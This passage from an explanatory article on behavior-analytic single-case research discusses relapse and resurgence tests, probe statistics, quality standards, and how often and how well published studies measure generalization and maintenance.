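If trouble starts when children's requests fail, one solution is delay-and-denial tolerance teaching, in which the child first learns to ask and then learns a calm response to being refused. *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment* (2025) describes a version in which the clinician grants about half of the child's requests. For the other half, the clinician says something like "we need to do a little work first" and gives back what the child wants only after the calm response.

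Hanley and colleagues (2014) used this kind of teaching and observed no problem behavior at the clinic or at home after 8 to 14 weeks of clinic visits. Their results don't show how the children would have coped if the adults had stopped responding to them altogether.

Kastner, Hood and Mitteer (2025), in *An Evaluation of Durability During and Following Delay-and-Denial Tolerance Teaching*, tested this in five applications of the treatment. They looked for resurgence and for renewal, in which problem behavior returns because the surroundings have changed. Renewal occurred in most of these applications but mostly stayed below the level that would worry a clinician. Resurgence occurred in two of the five tests in which requests stopped working.

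The result is encouraging but uncertain, because two failures in five tests are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The children also had other activities available during the test. When the researchers took these away, resurgence increased appreciably in one of the three participants who had not shown it before. Resurgence may therefore be more likely where a child has nothing else to do while being ignored, such as in a supermarket queue.

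The same treatments did worse in a more routine situation. As the researchers granted requests less and less often, problem behavior frequently returned, and when it did it tended to be serious. A clinic that ran only the extinction test would have been too optimistic about most of these children, but looking only at the reductions might have missed how well some of them could cope when every request was refused.

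Real disruptions can also happen together. Laboratory research in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (2026) suggests that time away from treatment and unrewarded requests could together bring back more problem behavior than either would alone. A child might manage a weekend without practice, or an unresponsive babysitter, but still do badly with an unresponsive babysitter after a two-week holiday.

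How long a setback lasts matters as much as whether it happens. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (2025) objects that researchers use "relapse" for brief increases that go away when treatment continues. Suppose two children each hit ten times in the first unrewarded session. One hits twice in the next session and not at all in the third, while the other is still hitting ten times a session a week after treatment has resumed. Both children showed resurgence, but only the second child's result should change the treatment plan.

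Recovery during the challenge means something different from recovery after treatment resumes. Extinction can reduce a behavior over several sessions, so a long challenge can also act as treatment. For this reason, the 2026 comparison of resurgence-mitigation strategies analyzed only the first three sessions of each challenge, although some of its studies had run ten.

### Is it right to put the gains at risk?

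If a researcher stops rewarding a child for waving, the child may stop waving, but the same kind of test after treatment for self-injury could lead a child to bang his head on the floor. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, found that destructive behavior returned in 19 of 25 cases when therapists reduced how often requests earned a reward. In some cases it was worse than its average before treatment.

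The figure is alarming, but it comes from an ordinary stage of treatment that most families can't avoid, which is the best argument for deliberate challenges. The requests will fail sooner or later, perhaps because a tablet's battery is flat, as in an example from the 2026 comparison. If the first failure happens in a five-minute session with somebody ready to block the child's hand, rather than in the back of a car, the team can learn from it and the child is fairly safe.

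The argument is much stronger when the team will use the result to decide whether to give more treatment. In the 2011 study, a child who did badly in a probe received more treatment, so the child who bore the risk could also benefit. If treatment has ended and there is no plan or money for more, a challenge gives researchers data but is hard on the family and doesn't help the child.

Reversals that serve mainly to prove causation are harder to justify. In the treatment study where clinicians granted half of the children's requests, they also ran a three-minute reversal. They refused the request, kept up the provocation until the problem behavior appeared, and then rewarded it for 30 seconds. This showed that the behavior still depended on its consequences and helped them decide what to teach next. Although the reversal was brief, it taught the child again that the old behavior works. Researchers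 can avoid this when a multiple baseline can establish causation instead.

Some researchers would rather avoid extinction altogether because of its side effects. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (2026) argues that extinction does not reliably lead to problematic outcomes, and that reward-based treatments often need it to work. Refusing it on principle could therefore deny some people an effective treatment. This is a reasonable defense of extinction as treatment, but using it to test whether a change will last requires a stronger justification. A child can be treated successfully without the test, and parents who have agreed to a treatment may not realize that they have also agreed to have it interrupted.

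Precautions can make a test safer but less realistic. A trainer who has stopped giving feedback on street crossing can still walk close enough to grab a student's arm, but then the student may be looking both ways because the trainer is there. If the trainer watches from a parked car, the test is much more like the student's future walks to school, but the trainer is too far away to help if the student steps in front of a van.

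## How are probe and follow-up results analyzed?

Researchers usually draw the results of a single-case study as a graph and judge it by eye, which they call visual analysis. Suppose a nurse approaches a child ten times a day for five days before training and five days after it, and the child waves this many times (the figures are invented):

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
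| Before training | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After training | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

*Randomization and Data-Analysis Items in Quality Standards for Single-Case Experimental Studies* (Heyvaert, Wendt and colleagues, 2015) lists the features analysts look for. The level, or average height of the points, rises here from 1 to 7.4. The trend is nearly flat before training and upward after it. Variability, or how much the points vary, is small in both rows. The rows don't overlap, since the child did better on the worst day after training than on the best day before it. Analysts also check latency, the delay before a change appears, and in this case the change appears on the first day.

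This record is easy to read because the baseline is steady and the effect is large. Heyvaert and colleagues call visual analysis conservative because it detects only effects that stand out on a graph. They recommend adding statistical analysis when the baseline is climbing or erratic, or when the effect is weak. Researchers still don't agree on rules for judging such cases by eye.

If the nurse had tested the child only once after training, the new level would depend on a single day, and the graph would show no trend or variability. A second probe would not reliably show a trend either, because two points always lie on a straight line. A drop from 7 to 5 would look like a downward trend whether the child was losing the skill or just had a slightly worse day. To distinguish between these, a researcher needs several probes under the same conditions to see how much the child's scores with the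 nurse normally vary.

If the horizontal axis counts sessions, a follow-up six months after training is plotted right next to the last training session, and a slow decline looks like a sudden drop. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016), in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016*, recommend an axis in days or weeks for this kind of reason.

The way observers record behavior can also make a graph misleading. In time sampling, an observer may note only whether a behavior occurred during each short interval. Enders, King and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Measurement Characteristics Within Single-Case Designs in Special Education*, found some form of time sampling in about a fifth of 1,425 articles. Suppose a boy hits himself once in each of three intervals at the end of treatment, and five times in each of three intervals at follow-up. Both sessions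 get the same score, although the number of hits rose from 3 to 15.

### What does zero out of ten rule out?

In Rincover and Koegel's outdoor test, four children answered none of the stranger's ten requests. Some of what they had learned may still have transferred, because a child who responds only occasionally can fail ten times in a row.

Take an invented child who answers 0 of 10 requests, and let *p* be the child's true rate of correct answers. If the trials are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

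*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This is a one-sided 95% bound: a true rate above about 26% would produce ten straight failures less than 5% of the time. The bound depends heavily on the number of trials:

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The uncertainty after ten trials may not matter much to a therapist, because a child who answers a quarter of a stranger's requests still needs more teaching. But ten trials are too few to support a researcher's stronger claim that the training had no effect outside the therapy room.

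The formula also assumes that, given the child's true rate, the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Trials with one child on one afternoon often break this assumption. The child may be ill, or may give up after the first correct answer goes unrewarded. Suppose a child answers every request on good days and none on bad days, and half of all days are bad. The child's true rate is 50%, but the child will score zero on half of all ten-trial probes, and the formula will wrongly put the rate below 26% each time.

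In that case, the ten trials contain no more information than one trial, for which the bound is 95%. Spreading the trials over several days helps, although scores on neighboring days can also resemble each other. Heyvaert and colleagues note that this resemblance, called autocorrelation, is common in single-case data and is one reason standard tests such as the *t*-test are often unsuitable.

### How much of the gain is left?

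Another invented child waves on 10% of approaches at baseline, 90% at the end of training and 60% at follow-up. The share of the gain that the child has retained is

(follow-up − baseline) / (end of training − baseline) = (60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 62.5%

The calculation needs scores from both baseline and the end of training. Comparing the follow-up score only with baseline shows a 50-point improvement but misses the loss since training, as with the man who echoed questions. Comparing it only with the end of training shows a 30-point loss but not whether any benefit lasted, which was Cone's objection to Walker and Buckley's analysis. If the baseline had been 55%, the same follow-up score would mean that the child had kept only 5 of the 35 points gained, or 14%.

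The retained share of 62.5% is less precise than it looks. If the follow-up consisted of ten approaches, the child waved on six of them, which is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88% (a two-sided 95% interval, again assuming independent trials). Even if we knew the other two rates exactly, the retained share could be anywhere from about 20% to 97%.

The ratio also becomes erratic when the original gain is small. A child who goes from 10% at baseline to 20% after treatment and 30% at follow-up has "retained" 200% of the gain, though each step could be a single extra wave. For such a child, reporting the three scores without the ratio is better.

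### What does an overlap index leave out?

Researchers who want to compare many children often summarize each graph with an effect index. One such index, the nonoverlap of all pairs, puts a number on the overlap that researchers otherwise judge by eye. The current handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US government service that reviews education research, explains how to calculate it. The researcher compares every score in one phase with every score in the other. A pair counts as 1 if the score from the later phase is better, 0.5 if the scores are tied and 0 if it is worse. The index is the average over all pairs.

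Suppose a child's baseline probes are 10, 20, 10, 0 and 20%, and the follow-up probes are 60 and 15%. (These figures are also invented.) This gives ten pairs:

| | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up of 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Follow-up of 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The index is 8/10, or 0.8, where 0.5 would mean no overall difference and 1 would mean no overlap.

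Heyvaert and colleagues list weaknesses of overlap indices, including insensitivity to trend, variability and effect size, and all three affect this example. The index would still be 0.8 if the score of 60 were 21 or 100. It would also be 0.8 if the child had scored 15 first and 60 later, which would be an improvement rather than the apparent decline here. The calculation also leaves out the end of training, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain the child has lost.

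The index of 0.8 is also based on only two follow-up probes. If we picked two of the seven scores at random and labeled them "follow-ups", 4 of the 21 possible pairs would give an index of 0.8 or more, so an index this high would occur about 19% of the time by chance.

Shuffling the scores resembles a randomization test, which compares the actual result with the results of every order the researcher might have used. Heyvaert and colleagues say that such a test is guaranteed to be valid only if the researcher randomly assigned the measurement occasions beforehand. A follow-up has to come after training, so the test doesn't suit a simple comparison of baseline with follow-up. It could suit generalization probes, for example if the researcher randomly chose three of six probes for the therapist to attend. There are 20 ways to choose them, just enough for the most extreme result to reach the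 usual 5% threshold.

### How the definition of relapse changes the count

Researchers who test whether problem behavior comes back need to define what counts as relapse. Podlesnik and colleagues compared two definitions in a 2025 reanalysis of clinical data from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The data covered common challenges to treatment, such as a change of context or less frequent rewards. The abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Different criteria affect prevalence of relapse of behavior targeted for treatment*.

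Most applied studies compare behavior during the challenge with the highest level in the five treatment sessions before it (the max-of-5 criterion). The alternative was the average of the last two treatment sessions (mean-of-2). Here is an invented child for whom the choice matters:

| | Number of hits per session |
| --- | --- |
| Last five treatment sessions | 8, 5, 2, 0, 0 |
| Three challenge sessions | 4, 3, 1 |

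The child has not relapsed under the max-of-5 criterion, because no challenge session exceeds its threshold of 8, but has relapsed under the mean-of-2 criterion, which has a threshold of 0.

Podlesnik and colleagues found that max-of-5 gave lower estimates of how common relapse was than mean-of-2. The highest of the last five scores can't be lower than the average of the last two, so if any score above the threshold counts as relapse, max-of-5 can never find more cases than mean-of-2. The two definitions could still have found the same number of cases, but the reanalysis showed that they give different prevalence in real clinical data.

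They were concerned that the treatment might still be taking effect in some of the five sessions, as in the example, where the 8 comes from a time when hitting was still falling. But mean-of-2 can be too sensitive. If the last five treatment sessions had 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0 hits, a single hit during the challenge would count as a relapse, although the child had also hit once in two of those sessions. Podlesnik and colleagues encourage researchers to weigh different approaches to reporting prevalence.

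A relapse rate is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how relapse was defined. Briggs and colleagues found that destructive behavior returned in 19 of 25 cases, but that figure is comparable only with counts that used the same threshold. Researchers should also choose the definition before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that makes the treatment look better. Tate and colleagues ask authors to say whether they chose their method of analysis in advance. Publishing the score for every session lets readers try another definition.

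### What do current standards require?

The What Works Clearinghouse rates studies as meeting its standards without reservations, meeting them with reservations, or not meeting them. Version 5.0 of its handbook (2022) is still in force, and its *Study Review Protocol* (2025) covers new reviews under those standards.

For the top rating, a multiple baseline design needs at least six data points in each person's baseline and five in each later phase. If a researcher wanted that rating for waving at nurses as a separate outcome in three children, the study would usually need at least 3 × (6 + 5) = 33 probe sessions, compared with the one or two that many studies run.

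Three points are enough if they are all identical, on the reasoning that more would add little. This is safer when each point summarizes more trials. If each of three zeros comes from ten approaches, there are 30 failures, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 10%, assuming the trials are independent. If each zero comes from a single approach, the bound is 63%.

The minimum numbers have been controversial. The CEC Division for Research (2021), part of a professional organization for special education, objected that two of the Clearinghouse's earlier single-case standards were making it harder to produce good research. Long baselines also delay children's treatment. Version 5.0 raised the baseline minimum from five to six but introduced the exception for identical scores.

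These rules apply to the comparison that shows whether the treatment worked. The single-case standards don't require a generalization probe or a follow-up. They mention a maintenance phase as optional, and extra phases with too few data points don't lower a study's rating. A study can earn the top rating with two follow-up probes or none, so the rating isn't evidence that the change lasted.

One rule in the handbook does affect generalization probes. It treats a change of setting between phases as a possible confounding factor, as when one condition takes place in a classroom and another on a playground. A researcher who compares a baseline in the therapy room with a later probe in the dining hall has this problem, and can avoid it by running baseline probes in the dining hall.

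In a reversal design, lasting change can keep a study from getting the top rating. Reviewers calculate the nonoverlap of all pairs between the first baseline and the phase after treatment stops, and the top rating requires a value no higher than 0.85. If a child keeps waving just as much without the sweets, the value will be close to 1, and the study can at best meet the standards with reservations. This rule makes sense for judging whether the sweets caused the waving, but someone who reads only top-rated studies could miss useful evidence of maintenance.

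The handbook calls the 0.85 cutoff relatively arbitrary. The follow-up scores of 60% and 15% in the earlier example have an index of 0.8, so the rule would count them as a return to baseline, even though 60% is three times the best baseline score. Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2021), in *Single-case design standards*, had recommended visual analysis to check whether a study meets the design standards. The cutoff is meant to imitate some of those visual judgments, but a reviewer looking at the graph would surely notice the 60% score.

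The Risk of Bias in N-of-1 Trials (RoBiNT) Scale, another tool for rating published studies, does have an item on generalization. Seven of its 15 items assess internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the change. The other eight, including the one on generalization, cover external validity and interpretation. *An Algorithm to Evaluate Methodological Rigor and Risk of Bias* (Perdices, Tate and Rosenkoetter, 2023) presents a way to convert scores on the scale into ratings of rigor, accounting for the different weights of the internal validity items. Readers interested in generalization should check the score on that item, because a study can rigorously establish what caused a change in the therapy room without testing the behavior anywhere else.

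SCRIBE, still in its 2016 version, is a checklist of 26 items for authors writing up a study. Several bear on probes and follow-ups:

- Authors should report the number and length of all phases, including maintenance and follow-up.
- They should define generalization measures as precisely as the main target behavior and say when they took them. Tate and colleagues recommend probing throughout all phases.
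- They should give each participant's raw data for every outcome.
- They should discuss the evidence that the treatment caused any change in the generalization measure.

A study can follow a reporting guideline and still provide weak evidence. For example, a paper may properly report that the researchers tested generalization once, after training, which lets readers see that the result has no baseline.

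### Do Clearinghouse reviews say enough about generalization?

A review of several tools for rating single-case studies found that they gave consistent results on whether a treatment had caused a change but differed considerably on generalization. The review criticized the What Works Clearinghouse's process for not capturing the details readers need to judge generalization. *What Works Clearinghouse Standards and Generalization of Single-Case Design Evidence* (2015) replied that this conclusion was reasonable based on the design standards alone, but explained how Clearinghouse reviewers also use review protocols and a review guide to gather information on generalization.

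The reply answers the complaint that nobody collects the details. But collecting them doesn't make them count toward the research rating, which under Version 5.0 still reflects how well the design can estimate the treatment's effect. The dispute was also mainly about whether findings apply to other people and places. A review could record each child's age, diagnosis and school, which would help a teacher decide whether to try the treatment, without recording whether any child used the skill outside the therapy room.

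It is unclear how long the Clearinghouse will keep reviewing individual studies. In February 2026, IES, the institute that runs it, announced 271 new reviews since October (*Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available*, 2026). The same month, the U.S. Department of Education published recommendations for reforming IES, including one to limit the Clearinghouse to practice guides and tools.

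## How often do published studies measure generalization and maintenance, and can the results be trusted?

Behavior analysts have complained since the 1970s that their colleagues seldom check whether a change in behavior spreads or lasts. Keeley and colleagues (1976), in *Operant Clinical Intervention*, reviewed treatment studies and found little evidence of generalization in the short term and almost none in the long term. *Publication trends in 22 years of the 'Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis'* updated Northup, Vollmer and Serrett's 1993 survey of the journal with a sample of 314 of the 1,704 articles published between 1993 and 2015. Most of the sampled articles still had neither a plan for generalization nor a follow-up.

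This is awkward for the journal that published Baer, Wolf and Risley's call for generality in 1968. But the journal also publishes articles that don't test a treatment, so the result doesn't mean that researchers failed to check most treatments. If a researcher works out why a child hits, or compares two ways of finding out which toys a child prefers, there is no trained behavior to look for in the playground or test again in six months, so a fair count would leave such articles out.

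### Counts from recent reviews

Reviews of a single kind of treatment avoid most of this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Management Interventions in Teaching Daily Living Skills* (Aydin, Sulu and Ari-Arat, 2024) covered 15 studies in which autistic people learned skills such as washing dishes by monitoring, prompting or rewarding themselves. *The effect of self-determination interventions on reading outcomes* (2026) covered 17 studies of students with learning disabilities, and *A systematic review of mealtime training for caregivers* (2026) covered 49 studies. *Behavioral Treatment for Speech and Language in Primary Progressive Aphasia* (Wauters, Croot and colleagues, 2023) reviewed therapy for a brain disease that causes people to gradually lose language.

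The table compares these reviews with Arredulfo and colleagues' 2026 review of sharing, helping and similar behavior. The aphasia figures come from the 45 studies that Wauters and colleagues rated as higher in quality. Sixteen of those studies analyzed their results for a group as a whole.

| Review | Years covered | Studies | Measured generalization | Measured maintenance | Quality of measurement |
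| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily living skills (Aydin and colleagues) | 1980–2023 | 15 | 5 (33%) | 7 (47%) | Usually two maintenance data points per person |
| Reading (*The effect of self-determination interventions on reading outcomes*) | to 2026 | 17 | 5 (29%) | 6 of 12 single-case studies (50%) | Two of the six maintenance measures were unclear |
| Mealtimes (*A systematic review of mealtime training for caregivers*) | to 2026 | 49 | 21 (43%) | 34 (69%) | Maintenance tests came 6 days to 3 years later |
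| Sharing and helping (Arredulfo and colleagues) | 1976–2024 | 74 | 46 (62%) | 46 (62%) | Only 23 articles tested for untrained responses |
| Aphasia (Wauters and colleagues) | 1994–2021 | 45 | 43 (96%) | 38 (84%) | Some people kept practicing before the maintenance test |

In three of the five reviews, studies measured maintenance more often than generalization, possibly because a researcher can test maintenance by returning to the same room with the same materials, whereas a generalization probe needs a new place, person or task.

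In *On the longevity of behavioral interventions for challenging behavior*, Scott and colleagues (2023) reviewed seven years of research and counted participants rather than studies. They found at least one measure of maintenance, fading or follow-up for most participants. Fading is the gradual removal of a treatment, so this count can include people who were never tested after treatment had completely stopped.

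### How can the choice of studies change the percentage?

The share of studies measuring generalization ranges from 29% to 96%, and some of this spread comes from how the reviewers found their studies. Imagine that 200 studies have taught children to share, and that 60 of them measured generalization or maintenance. A reviewer searches for "sharing" and either "generalization" or "maintenance". The search finds 50 of the 60, because authors tend to mention such results in their abstracts, but only the 10 of the other 140 that happen to use one of the words. The reviewer then reports that 50 of the 60 studies found by the search (83%) measured generalization or maintenance, when the true figure is 60 out of 200 (30%).

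Arredulfo and colleagues used this kind of search and added articles from reference lists. They found that 55 of 74 articles (74%) assessed generalization, maintenance, or both. That percentage is probably too high for research on sharing and helping as a whole. Because the other 19 articles assessed neither, they still thought the field gives these outcomes too little emphasis. They also found that the gap between the number of articles teaching these skills and the number testing generalization or maintenance had widened over the last 13 years.

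The review contains an error that makes the field look more thorough. It says that 46 of the 55 articles, or 88%, measured both outcomes. In fact 46 out of 55 is 84%, and 46 can't be the number that measured both. The review's own totals are 46 articles for generalization and 46 for maintenance. Since each of the 55 articles measured at least one, the number that measured both must be

46 + 46 − 55 = 37

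This is 67% of the 55 articles and exactly half of the full 74.

The reported rate can depend even more on whether a review counts studies that measured either outcome or only those that measured both. In the self-management review, nine of the 15 studies (60%) measured generalization or maintenance, but only three (20%) measured both.

Some reviews can't show how often researchers measure an outcome, because they include only studies that measured it. *Assessing Generalization in Single-Case Research Studies Teaching Core Academic Content* (McDonnell, Jameson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of students with intellectual and developmental disabilities. All 31 assessed generalization, because this was required for inclusion. The review can still show how well researchers measure generalization.

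The aphasia review is the clearest exception to the complaint that researchers rarely measure these outcomes, and the usual method of testing word-finding therapy may help explain why. A therapist might train a person to name one set of pictures and leave a second set untrained. Researchers can use the second set to help judge whether the therapy caused the improvement, and also to measure generalization to other words with almost no extra work. Many of the designs that Wauters and colleagues accepted as higher quality required a control condition or control items, so their selection may have favored studies with untrained sets. The figures could be lower among the other 58 of the 103 studies they found.

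Naming untrained pictures is also a modest kind of generalization. A woman who can name more pictures in the clinic may still be unable to ask for the salt at dinner. The reviewers accepted several kinds of evidence, including untrained words, new pictures of trained objects, conversation and standardized language tests. So the high count of 43 studies doesn't mean they all tested whether people could communicate better at home.

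Studies in the self-management and reading reviews rarely measured generalization; only about a third did. Research on sharing and helping also rarely measured response generalization, which 23 of the 74 articles (31%) assessed. In mealtime research, only one of the 49 studies tested whether the caregivers' training generalized. Another 20 assessed generalization, but only of the mealtime intervention.

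The phrase is wrong for the aphasia studies and doesn't describe maintenance well in research on mealtimes or challenging behavior. Researchers in those areas often measure maintenance but don't measure it well enough, or don't report enough about how they did it.

### How good are the measurements?

Hong, Kawaminami and colleagues (2018), in *Tablet-based interventions for individuals with ASD*, reviewed 21 studies that assessed generalization or maintenance in autistic people. Fewer than a third had more than three data points in each generalization and maintenance condition. About half didn't report how long after treatment they tested maintenance, so readers couldn't tell whether a skill had lasted a week or a year. The studies were relatively strong on agreement between observers. More than half checked it in at least 20% of sessions and met the minimum standard.

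Scott and colleagues found that researchers studying challenging behavior also seldom reported the delay before a measurement. In the reading review, only one of the six single-case studies that assessed maintenance clearly did so more than three months later. The others stopped within six weeks or were unclear about the timing.

In the small group of studies that Aydin and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured generalization less often than maintenance but tended to measure it better. Three of the five generalization phases met an adapted version of the What Works Clearinghouse standards, compared with only two of the seven maintenance phases. Five of the seven studies that measured maintenance had two maintenance data points per person, one had a single point, and one had ten.

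The same studies had almost perfect effect sizes. Aydin and colleagues used Tau-*U*, an overlap index that can also correct for a trend in the baseline. It came to between 0.92 and 1 for every study's generalization phase and between 0.94 and 1 for every maintenance phase they could analyze, although the confidence intervals were wide. The calculation compared these phases with the baseline, which makes a high score easy to get when the person could do nothing before training. In this invented record, a man learns to wash dishes:

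| | Steps done correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Five baseline sessions | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| End of training | 100% |
| Two maintenance tests | 30%, 20% |

Both maintenance scores are better than every baseline score, so Tau-*U* is 1, the highest possible value. But the man's score has fallen by at least 70 points since training ended, and he can no longer wash the dishes without a lot of help.

Hong and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing maintenance with treatment. They found a strong effect between baseline and maintenance, but only a small one between treatment and maintenance. This suggests that people kept much of what they had gained, at least until the test. The two comparisons together are much better evidence of maintenance than the baseline comparison alone, but they would be more useful if more of the studies had said when the test took place.

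Another problem is that some studies measure "maintenance" while the treatment is still running. *Maintenance and Generalization in Functional Behavior Assessment/Behavior Intervention Plan Literature* (Pennington et al., 2019) reviewed school studies in which researchers worked out why a student misbehaved and designed a plan to address the cause. Many researchers kept using the plan during the maintenance phase or in the settings where they tested generalization. Good behavior under these conditions shows that the plan still works, but it doesn't show that the change would last without it.

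A reviewer who counts the word "maintenance" will include some studies that only measured continued treatment. Behaviorist Book Club's *Measures of Impact in Behavior Analytic Journals* describes a review of four behavior analytic journals, presented by Joseph Lambert, that avoids this problem. The reviewers classified each phase by its procedures and ignored its label. They found that procedures for maintenance and generalization varied widely. Some "maintenance" phases removed the treatment to see whether the change would last, while others kept parts of it in place to help the change last.

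Even when a behavior appears in a new setting, the study may not show that training caused it. Of the 31 studies that McDonnell and colleagues reviewed, 22 showed that the teaching caused students to learn the skill. Only four of these 22 also showed that the teaching caused the generalization. In the other 18, the teaching may well have caused it, but the design couldn't establish that. A study with a single probe after training and none before it would have this problem.

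All 31 studies include a generalization result, but only 13% include both kinds of causal evidence.

The reviews also have weaknesses. May, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, rated 64 systematic reviews from seven behavior analysis journals, and all 64 received the lowest rating, "critically low". Common faults were no registered plan, weak assessment of bias in the included studies, and no check for publication bias, the tendency for studies with good results to be published more often. The rating scale is strict, and reviews in other fields also do badly on it. May and colleagues cite an assessment in which 53 of 60 reviews of depression treatments got the same rating. On a second scale, the behavior analysis reviews met an average of 44% of the criteria, and this figure had been rising by about one percentage point a year.

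These faults matter less when counting how many studies ran a follow-up than when estimating how well a treatment works. A reviewer can count follow-ups correctly without registering a plan. But if the reviewer never saw some studies because their results were disappointing, the average effect will be too high, even if it is calculated carefully.

### Why are the results so positive?

In 1977, Stokes and Baer reviewed about 270 studies. In about 135 of them, the researchers looked for generalization without doing anything to bring it about, an approach Stokes and Baer called "train and hope". About 90% of those 135 studies reported that generalization occurred.

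This is surprising in an article whose main message was that researchers should program generalization and not wait for it to happen. If generalization occurs nine times out of ten without programming, there is little need to program it. Stokes and Baer suspected that researchers were more likely to report generalization when they found it.

Researchers now seem to use "train and hope" less often, at least for generalization. Arredulfo and colleagues classified two of their 55 articles as "train and hope" for generalization and 17 for maintenance. The low figure for generalization may partly reflect generous coding. The reviewers credited 40 articles with programming "common stimuli", meaning that something from the place where the skill was needed, such as a toy or a classmate, was also present during teaching. Authors rarely said which strategy they were using, and some may have used the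 same toys in both places because those were the toys they had.

Recent results are still very positive. All 45 of the higher-quality aphasia studies reported improvement on a main outcome. Of the 43 that measured generalization, 34 (79%) reported it, and of the 38 that measured maintenance, 34 (89%) reported it. In the mealtime review, the person being fed improved in 47 of the 49 studies and made variable progress in the other two.

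Part of the explanation for the aphasia results is the way the reviewers counted successes. When a study reported on several people separately, Wauters and colleagues counted it as a success if at least one of them succeeded. The more people a study has, the easier this is. If each person has the same chance *p* of generalizing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people generalizes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

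| Chance for each person | Study of one person | Study of two | Study of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 62% | 62% | 86% | 98% |

Wauters and colleagues saw the problem with counting only studies, so they also counted individual people in the 29 single-subject studies. Of 56 people, 53 improved on a main outcome, and 33 of those 53 (62%) showed generalization. If we count the three people who didn't improve as failures, the figure is 59%. Maintenance was more common, with 39 of the 46 people tested (85%) keeping their gains. These figures are much more useful to a patient deciding whether to begin therapy than the percentage of studies with at least one success.

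If each study that Stokes and Baer reviewed had four participants and counted as a success when at least one of them generalized, each participant would need only about a 44% chance of generalizing to produce a 90% success rate. Counting this generously could therefore produce the 90% figure even if researchers had reported every result. It is hard to tell how much of the figure arose this way, because articles can define success in many ways, and some might also have counted a child who waved at one nurse out of ten.

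Selective reporting could produce the same figure. Leaving out bad results can make an outcome look both more successful and less often measured than it is. Imagine that 90 research teams test for generalization, and 45 find it. All 45 report it, but only five of the other 45 mention their probes. Readers will then see 50 studies that tested for generalization, and 45 of them (90%) found it, although the true success rate is 50%. Readers will also conclude that the other 40 teams never tested for it.

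More generally, if the true success rate is *s*, and researchers report every success but only a fraction *f* of failures, the success rate that readers see is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

For readers to see a rate of 90% when the true rate is 60%, researchers would have to report only one failure in six. If the true rate is 80%, they would have to report about four in nine. So this explanation requires researchers to leave out a much larger share of failures if generalization is fairly uncommon than if it usually happens.

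Generalization probes are easy to leave out because the main quality standards don't require them. If two probes at a child's home give poor results, the researcher can publish the rest of the study without them, and nobody will notice they are missing. The researcher may not think of this as hiding results, reasoning that there were only two probes and the child had a cold.

There is some direct evidence that single-case researchers publish selectively. *Publication bias in studies of an applied behavior-analytic intervention* (Sham and Smith, 2014) compared 21 published studies of pivotal response treatment, a well-established treatment for autistic children, with 10 unpublished dissertations on it. The average percentage of nonoverlapping data, which is the share of treatment sessions with a better score than the best baseline session, was 22% higher in the published studies, although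 the two groups of studies used similar methods.

Dissertations are useful for estimating publication bias because students usually have to submit them whatever the result. However, students may also be less experienced therapists, so their treatments might have worked less well. The dissertations and published studies used similar methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The comparison could also understate the bias, because it misses studies that researchers never wrote up.

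The evidence is mixed. *Self‐management interventions for reducing challenging behaviors among school‐age students*, a 2022 review, found no significant difference in effect size between journal articles and dissertations or theses. There may have been no bias in that area, or too few studies to detect it. The review also notes that there is no standard way to assess reporting bias in reviews of single-case research. *A survey of publication practices of single‐case design researchers* says that only a few studies have examined publication bias, and that these suggest it may occur.

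Tincani and Travers (2019), in *Replication Research, Publication Bias, and Applied Behavior Analysis*, connect the problem with psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers failed to reproduce many published findings. Most of the documented failures come from group studies, but they argue that behavior analysts should also worry about the publication bias that contributed to those failures. Single-case research has its own source of this bias, since its standard evidence that an experiment worked is a graph showing a clear change in behavior each time the treatment starts. If the line stays flat, a reviewer may see a failed experiment, even though the researcher has learned that the treatment doesn't help this child.

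A register of planned studies makes missing results easier to find, because it lists studies before their results are known. Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues used one to examine completed trials of early treatments for autistic children. Only 64% of the trials had led to a published report, and only 7% had results on the register itself. They also found that 25% of the studies eligible for an earlier meta-analysis had to be left out because of inadequate reporting. These trials may differ in many ways from a typical single-case study, so the percentages can't be applied to single-case research. But they show how much can go missing in a neighboring field without journal readers knowing.

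None of this research directly tests what Stokes and Baer suspected, because it deals with the effects of treatments in general and they were concerned with generalization. A closer test would compare students' dissertations with the journal articles they later became. If a dissertation reported four generalization probes and the article reported only the two with good results, that would be the kind of selective reporting Stokes and Baer had in mind.

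Selective reporting is a plausible cause of the high success rates, and Sham and Smith's work makes it more plausible, but the size of its effect is not yet known. The person-by-person results show that generous counting contributed to the study-level figures for aphasia. Testing with the experimenter in the room may also inflate success rates, as may "maintenance" phases in which treatment continues. Therapists therefore shouldn't read the 90% as the chance that a particular child will generalize.

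### Why do researchers leave out follow-ups?

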